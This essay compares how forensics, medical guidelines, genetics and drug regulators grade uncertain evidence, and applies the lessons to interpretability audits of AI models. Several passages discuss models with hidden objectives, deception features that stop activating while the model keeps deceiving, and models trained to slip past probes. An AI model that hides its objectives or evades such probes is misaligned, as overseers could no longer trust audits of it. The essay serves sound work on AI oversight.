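A well-calibrated grade can still mislead readers. Martire, Kemp and colleagues (2013), in *The expression and interpretation of uncertain forensic science evidence*, asked 494 people to read a summary of a theft trial in which an expert testified for the prosecution. Some read that the findings gave "weak or limited" support for guilt, which stood for a likelihood ratio of 4.5. This should have made them more confident that the defendant was guilty, for example by moving a juror from 10% to 33%, but they tended to become less confident.

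Martire and colleagues call this the weak evidence effect. In a second experiment with 411 people, they found it again for weak evidence of guilt, but not for weak evidence of innocence. They think this may be because people expect a prosecution expert to have something substantial to say, and so take weak evidence as a sign that the case is poor.

The format of the evidence makes a big difference. In a later experiment that Morrison and colleagues review, 64% of people showed the effect when they received only the verbal grade. This fell to 32% when they also saw the full scale, and to 13% when they received a number instead. Readers of a safety case could easily make the same mistake. Anthropic's April risk update listed ten "weak" factors, each supposed to make harm less likely, and a reader could take some of them as bad news.

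Reporting the strength of evidence as a number has problems too. Morrison and colleagues reviewed 17 papers and found that people nearly always changed their beliefs far less than Bayes' theorem requires. A likelihood ratio of a million often had the effect of a ratio below ten. Someone who starts out 10% sure should end up more than 99.99% sure after a ratio of a million, but a ratio of ten would take them only to 53%. People's belief may also rise in a single jump as the ratio increases, so that they treat 5 much like 55 and 550 much like 550,000.

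In one experiment, explaining likelihood ratios to people hardly helped. Of those who heard the explanation, 3% updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 0.7% of those who didn't. Another 13% of those who heard it and 17% of those who didn't seemed to commit the prosecutor's fallacy, which is to ignore the prior odds and read "1,000 times more probable if the defendant left the print" as "1,000 to 1 that the defendant left the print". Some participants may have doubted the expert rather than misunderstood the number.

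None of this shows that verdicts are easier to understand. According to *Current state*, a review of DNA evidence, Bali and Martire gave people a complete expert report and found no significant difference between numbers, verbal grades and categorical conclusions. People do seem to take error rates into account. In a mock-jury experiment summarised by CSAFE, an American centre for forensic statistics, jurors gave fingerprint evidence less weight after learning that examiners make mistakes.

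Overseers of AI models could do better than jurors because they will read many safety cases and can use a calculator. An auditor could also do the arithmetic for them and provide a table showing what each starting probability would become after the audit. But in two of the studies that Morrison and colleagues review, people who were given such a chart still updated too little.

### Where the comparison with AI audits breaks down

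Forensic researchers can easily create test cases. They ask someone to touch a surface and take that person's prints, so they know the answer for certain. Ulery and colleagues could therefore estimate the rate of false identifications from more than 4,000 comparisons, and most participants who answered a survey thought the prints resembled real casework. Auditors have only a few dozen models with planted flaws, and those flaws may not resemble real ones. Unlike a fingerprint, a model can also change in response to the methods used to examine it, as when developers train it against a probe.

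An audit result, such as "no hidden objective found", is equivalent to a fingerprint conclusion, but the explanation behind it is not. An explanation has no error rate until someone specifies what auditors will conclude from it.

The point about following procedures does apply to interpretability. Swofford and colleagues argue that a laboratory without detailed written procedures can't meaningfully claim to use a reliable method, because nobody can tell which performance data apply to it. Interpretability auditors often choose new probes, prompts and interventions as they go. That may be the best way to find a problem, but it makes the detection rate from one audit weak evidence of the rate in the next. Auditors could first run a fixed procedure with known error rates, then investigate freely. They could directly show others anything the free investigation found, but if it found nothing,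 they would claim only what the fixed procedure supports.

Courts also separate the roles of expert and decider, so the examiner reports on the prints and the judge or jury weighs the whole case. *Shifting decision thresholds* argues that examiners should not adjust their thresholds to the strength of the other evidence, which they usually know only from police and prosecutors. The defence can call its own expert.

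An AI developer may train the model, explain its internals, grade the explanation, decide whether to release the model and collect the revenue. Reporting a likelihood ratio would then do little good, because the same company would also choose the prior and the cut-off. The ratio would be more useful if an outside auditor reported it to a regulator who set the prior and the cut-off. Someone would still have to be paid to act as the opposing expert and argue that the model is unsafe.

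## What medicine does with evidence of different strength

In medicine, the people who produce evidence are often not the ones who act on it. Researchers run studies, reviewers grade them, and a guideline panel, laboratory or regulator decides what to do. Each of these decision-makers has a set of written rules for turning graded evidence into a decision.

### Certainty first, then a recommendation

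Many treatment guidelines use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations), which has four levels of certainty. *The Effectiveness of Therapeutic Exercise Interventions With Virtual Reality on Balance*, a review of exercise after a stroke, defines them. "High" means that reviewers are very confident that a treatment's true effect is close to the estimate. "Moderate" means that the true effect is probably close but could be substantially different. "Low" means that it may well be substantially different, and "very low" means that it probably is.

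Under *Core GRADE 4* (2025), evidence from randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the treatment, starts with a high rating. Evidence from other studies starts with a low rating, because the patients who got the treatment may have differed from the rest in other ways. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons. They can raise it if the effect is large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the remaining biases would probably have hidden an effect rather than created one.

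Nobody designed GRADE for AI audits, but its five reasons for lowering a rating fit them well:

| Reason to lower the rating | Possible example in an audit |
|---|---|
| Flaws in how researchers designed or ran the study | The metric can rise for reasons unrelated to the behaviour |
| Inconsistent results | A circuit scores 87% with one ablation method and 22% with another |
| Indirectness | The prompts are unlike those in real use |
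| Imprecision | The detection rate comes from five practice models |
| Publication bias | The developer reports only the probes that worked |

A serious problem normally lowers the rating by one level. An audit that started at high because the auditors had intervened on the model would fall to low after two serious problems.

*Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* explains that reviewers rate the certainty of evidence for each outcome separately. The same trials might give high certainty about blood pressure and low certainty about strokes. Similarly, an audit of an AI model could give moderate certainty that particular components cause refusals and very low certainty that the model has no hidden objective.

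A guideline panel then decides what to recommend through a different process. According to Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues (2025), the panel considers what patients value and chooses the smallest difference they would find important. Suppose patients would accept a drug's side effects only if it prevented at least 10 strokes per 1,000 people. If the evidence is compatible with anything from 5 to 25 fewer strokes per 1,000, the panel can be confident that the drug prevents strokes but still not know whether it is worth taking.

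Panels generally make strong recommendations only when certainty in the evidence is high or moderate. When it is low, they make conditional recommendations in all but special circumstances. This cut-off applies to the recommendation, and the evidence's grade stays on record for anyone who disagrees. Similarly, an overseer could let low-certainty evidence support, at most, a release with conditions.

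GRADE has become popular faster than it has been tested. In *From the Trenches*, Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues (2012) noted that much had been written about the method but that it had seldom been evaluated empirically. In their study, two reviewers independently graded the evidence in three systematic reviews, which together covered 29 comparisons and 12 outcomes. Such a study can show which judgements cause trouble, but results from one pair of reviewers are weak evidence of how well another pair would agree. It also doesn't test calibration, which would require checking how often later, larger trials overturn "high certainty" findings compared with "low certainty" ones.

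GRADE makes disagreements easier to resolve. If one reviewer rates the evidence high and another rates it low, they can compare their reasons and may find that they disagree only about, say, indirectness. If two people score an explanation 0.8 and 0.5, the scores alone don't give them reasons to compare.

### Adding up the evidence on a gene variant

Geneticists go further and attach numbers to the words. A genetic test often finds a variant, a difference in someone's DNA that may cause disease. The laboratory labels it pathogenic (disease-causing), likely pathogenic, of uncertain significance, likely benign or benign. Treatment and prevention depend on the label, and Laner (2026) tells laboratory staff that the label is a matter of life or death for many patients.

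Guidelines from the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) and the Association for Molecular Pathology grade each finding as supporting, moderate, strong or very strong. In 2018 Tavtigian and colleagues converted these words into likelihood ratios, which geneticists call odds of pathogenicity. *OtoVCE*, a paper on inherited hearing loss, gives the formula. If *O* is the value of a very strong finding, then

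strong = *O*^(1/2), moderate = *O*^(1/4), supporting = *O*^(1/8)

With *O* set at 350, a strong finding has a value of 18.7, a moderate one 4.33 and a supporting one 2.08. Each value is the square root of the value for the next stronger level, so two supporting findings equal one moderate finding, and two moderate findings equal one strong finding. Laboratories can therefore use points. Mayo Clinic (2026) lists 8 for very strong evidence, 4 for strong, 2 for moderate and 1 for supporting, with negative points for evidence that a variant is harmless. Each point is a weight of evidence of about 3.2 decibans.

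Suppose a laboratory has three findings about a variant. A well-established laboratory test shows that it damages a protein (strong), it lies in a part of the gene where harmful variants cluster (moderate), and prediction software rates it harmful (supporting). That makes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 points, and the combined likelihood ratio is

18.7 × 4.33 × 2.08 ≈ 168

The method assumes that a variant has a 10% chance of being pathogenic before anyone looks at the evidence, which is odds of 1 to 9. The new odds are 168 to 9, or a probability of about 95%, and the label is "likely pathogenic". The whole scale, with Laner's cut-offs, looks like this:

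| Points | Probability that the variant is pathogenic | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | At least 99.4% | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | 90% to 98.8% | Likely pathogenic |
| 0 to 5 | 10% to 81% | Uncertain significance |
| −1 to −3 | 5% to 1.2% | Likely benign |
| −4 or less | At most 0.6% | Benign |

The middle label, "uncertain", loses the most information. It covers both a variant with no evidence either way and one with an 81% chance of causing disease, although a doctor might want to follow up the second much more urgently. A laboratory can preserve this difference by reporting the points as well as the label. The boundaries are also partly conventional, since Mayo Clinic calls a variant benign only at −6 points.

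The 10% starting probability also affects the result. With the same 7 points, a variant that started at 1% would reach 63%, and one that started at 50% would reach 99.4%. Geneticists lose some accuracy in particular cases by using 10% for every variant, but two laboratories with the same evidence should arrive at the same label. An AI regulator could likewise set one starting probability for all developers, which would stop them from choosing a convenient one.

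The labels themselves wouldn't transfer. In the earlier example of an audit with a 70% detection rate and 5% false alarms, an alarm would be worth 3.6 points and a clean result −1.6. The clean result would be enough to call the model "likely benign", because the scale starts at a 10% chance of being harmful, which is also the cut-off for that label, and any net evidence of harmlessness takes a variant below it. An overseer who required a 1% chance of being harmful would need −3.3 points, about twice what the clean result provides.

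Adding points also assumes that the findings are independent once we know whether the variant is harmful. Geneticists partly guard against dependent findings by using caps. *OtoVCE* notes that the guidelines limit how much purely computational evidence can count, so a laboratory can't reach "pathogenic" by running ten similar prediction programs. Auditors could likewise cap the total from all methods that use the same prompts. A cap is cruder than modelling the dependence, but easier to apply.

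The laboratory test in the example is the closest equivalent to an explanation of a model, because it shows a mechanism rather than a disease. *Recommendations for application of the functional evidence PS3/BS3 criterion* (Brnich, Abou Tayoun and colleagues, 2019) addresses how to use such tests. The guidelines treat them as strong evidence if they are "well-established", and the points scale gives that phrase a definite meaning. Even a test that detects every harmful variant needs a false-alarm rate of about 5% or less to reach the 18.7 required for strong evidence. Ten known harmless variants would be too few to show whether it met that standard. The test earns no points for showing a mechanism, and a probe or circuit shouldn't either.

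The points system is not yet the official standard. Biesecker, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, describe version 4.0, which includes Bayesian points and adds flow diagrams to guide laboratories. ClinGen, a programme that curates information about genes, warns in its *SVCv4 Pilot Calculator* that the framework is a draft and the tool is not for clinical use. It was still changing the calculator in July 2026, when its *All v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026) recorded a new cap on overlapping evidence about splicing, the process by which cells edit the RNA copied from a gene.

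Classifying a genetic variant as "pathogenic" expresses confidence that it can cause disease. Even if the classification is correct, patients still need to know how likely they are to fall ill. The ACMG is preparing a *Points to Consider* statement on treating inherited cancer risk as a continuum instead of a binary category. Safety cases can similarly confuse how sure the overseer is that a model has a flaw with how much harm the flaw would do.

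### The significance threshold and what it does to results

The best-known cut-off in medicine is the one drug regulators apply to a trial's *p*-value, the probability that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least as favourable as the one observed. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) commonly expects a one-sided *p*-value below 0.025, which corresponds to a two-sided 0.05.

The threshold limits how often useless drugs succeed, but the share of successful drugs that are useless also depends on what companies test. Suppose they test 1,000 drugs, 100 of which work, and trials detect 90% of those. The trials will produce 90 true successes and about 22 false ones, so about 80% of the successful drugs work. If only 10 of the 1,000 work, the trials will produce 9 true successes and about 25 false ones. The FDA's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness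 for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) accepts this reasoning and warns that the usual threshold may be too lenient when the prior chance of success is low, for example because nobody understands the disease or the drug's mechanism well.

A sharp threshold also gives researchers an incentive to push their results past it. If they measure five unrelated outcomes of a useless drug and report whichever looks best, the chance of a "significant" result rises from 2.5% to about 12%. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, looked for signs of this in 10,120 *p*-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 drug trials. The number of results jumped just past the 5% threshold among trials registered after they had begun, but not among trials registered beforehand.

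Less depends on secondary outcomes, and they showed no jump in either group. This suggests the bunching comes from the stakes rather than from a quirk of the statistics. The difference between the groups also persisted when Decker and Ottaviani compared trials by the same sponsor, though they can't prove that registration caused it. They also can't tell whether researchers were reanalysing their data until it passed or leaving failures unreported.

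Pass-fail rules therefore don't inevitably cause bunching. Registration on the site doesn't require a full analysis plan, and researchers can edit their entries later, but the site keeps every version. Interpretability has no such register. A developer who tries several ablation methods until a circuit clears 80% leaves no public record of the attempts unless it publishes them.

### One trial or two

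American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug is effective, meaning adequate and well-controlled investigations from which qualified experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect. The law doesn't mention *p*-values. The standard is pass-fail, but applying it requires a graded judgement of the evidence. The FDA must also find that the drug is safe for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its risks.

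For decades the FDA normally wanted two trials. If a drug does nothing, one trial has a 2.5% chance of succeeding anyway, while two independent trials have about a 0.06% chance of both succeeding. Since 1997 the law has also allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence. In February 2026 two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary, announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that this option would become the default.

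They argue that counting trials is a poor way to grade evidence, because two trials with an inadequate comparison group can both be wrong. They add that developers no longer pick substances blindly, since developers can often show how a drug works and measure its intermediate effects. They can still ask for a second trial when the mechanism is unclear or the trial measures only a surrogate outcome.

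The change was smaller in practice than it sounds. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that one had been the most common number of studies behind a new approval since 2017. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reported that former senior officials nevertheless criticised how the agency had developed and announced the policy. In its June draft guidance, the FDA supports the new direction but asks for either a "highly persuasive" trial or a strong source of confirmatory evidence. By December both officials had left their posts, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The European Medicines Agency also accepts single trials, but only "exceptionally compelling" ones, and in September its leaders objected to making one trial a rigid default.

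The FDA sometimes accepts evidence about how a drug works as the confirmatory evidence. Scientists must understand the disease well, and the drug must clearly act on its main cause, as when a single faulty gene causes the disease and the drug corrects the fault. Even then, evidence about the mechanism supplements a trial and doesn't replace it. Auditors' explanations could likewise reduce the behavioural testing that an overseer requires, but only where the auditors understood the relevant mechanism itself, rather than 80% of a related one.

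### Stating the probability directly

Regulators could skip the *p*-value and ask how likely the drug is to work. The FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft from January, describes trials that succeed if

Pr(*d* > *a*) > *c*

Here *d* is the size of the drug's effect, *a* is the smallest effect that would count as beneficial, and *c* is the required probability. If the calculated probability is 0.98, there is a 2% chance that the drug's effect is too small to count as beneficial, and the regulator can consider whether that is acceptable for this disease. The draft lets the threshold depend on the harm from approving a useless drug and from rejecting a good one. This is the same reasoning as basing the cut-off for releasing a model on the harm from each kind of error.

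A company could choose an overly optimistic prior, so the FDA wants the prior specified and justified in the protocol. It suggests sceptical priors where similar drugs have repeatedly failed, and it accepts that some Bayesian trials should still meet the traditional limit on false positives. Companies have already used the approach. For example, the main trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections approved in 2022, formally incorporated data from an earlier trial.

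The guidance was still a draft in June, but it shows that a regulator can use a probability throughout and still end with a pass-fail rule for the trial. The rule is credible because both sides agree on *a*, *c* and the prior before the results arrive.

### Measures that stand in for an outcome

Some outcomes take years to observe, so researchers use a surrogate, a measure they expect to predict the outcome. A cancer trial might measure tumour size instead of survival. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval based on a surrogate, with a confirmatory trial to follow, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*. The surrogate must be "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. For traditional approval, researchers must have validated it.

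An explanation of a model is a surrogate in this sense. The overseer wants to know what the model will do after release, but nobody has observed that yet, so the overseer examines the model's internals instead.

Surrogates sometimes work very well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on blood counts. Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease then fell so sharply that the drop shows up in national statistics.

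The classic example of drugs improving a risk marker while increasing deaths comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which published its main results in 1991. People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats. In the trial, patients whose extra beats had already been suppressed by a drug received either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about 48 additional deaths for every 1,000 patients treated.

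The measurement was sound, since extra heartbeats did predict death and the drugs did suppress them. The mistake was to assume that a drug that improved the surrogate would also improve the outcome.

A developer would make the same mistake by training a model until a feature linked to deception stopped activating, then assuming the model had become honest. To validate the feature for this purpose, researchers would need to repeat the training on many deceptive models and check whether those in which the feature stopped activating also stopped deceiving.

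I would put today's best explanations in the FDA's "reasonably likely" category at most, and many below it. The corresponding decision would be a provisional release, with a stated plan for collecting better evidence and a date by which the developer must withdraw the model if it hasn't collected that evidence.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

That plan is harder to write for a model than for a drug. In a confirmatory trial, each patient is a separate test of the drug, and researchers can count deaths in two groups. They have nothing comparable to count with a single model, so a year without an incident would confirm much less than a year of trial data. Withdrawal may also come too late if someone has already copied the model, or if the harm is catastrophic.

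Surrogates in drug approval also usually stand in for a benefit, whereas the auditors' explanation stands in for the absence of a harm. The absence of a harm is harder to show in medicine too. The FDA notes that a trial can be big enough to show that a drug works but too small to show that it is safe. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, there is a 74% chance that it will kill nobody in a trial of 3,000. Regulators therefore require more patients and keep collecting reports after approval, neither of which depends much on understanding the mechanism.

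Training against a probe can also change a model's internals, whereas a drug can't learn to pass its trial. Researchers who validated a measure on one model might therefore need to validate it again for the next.

Finally, the FDA accepts more uncertainty for serious diseases partly because many patients tell it they would take a less certain treatment to get it sooner. These patients bear most of the risk, and they can refuse the drug. Many of the people a misaligned model might harm never use it and had no say in its release, so a "reasonably likely" surrogate that is good enough for a dying patient may not be good enough for them.
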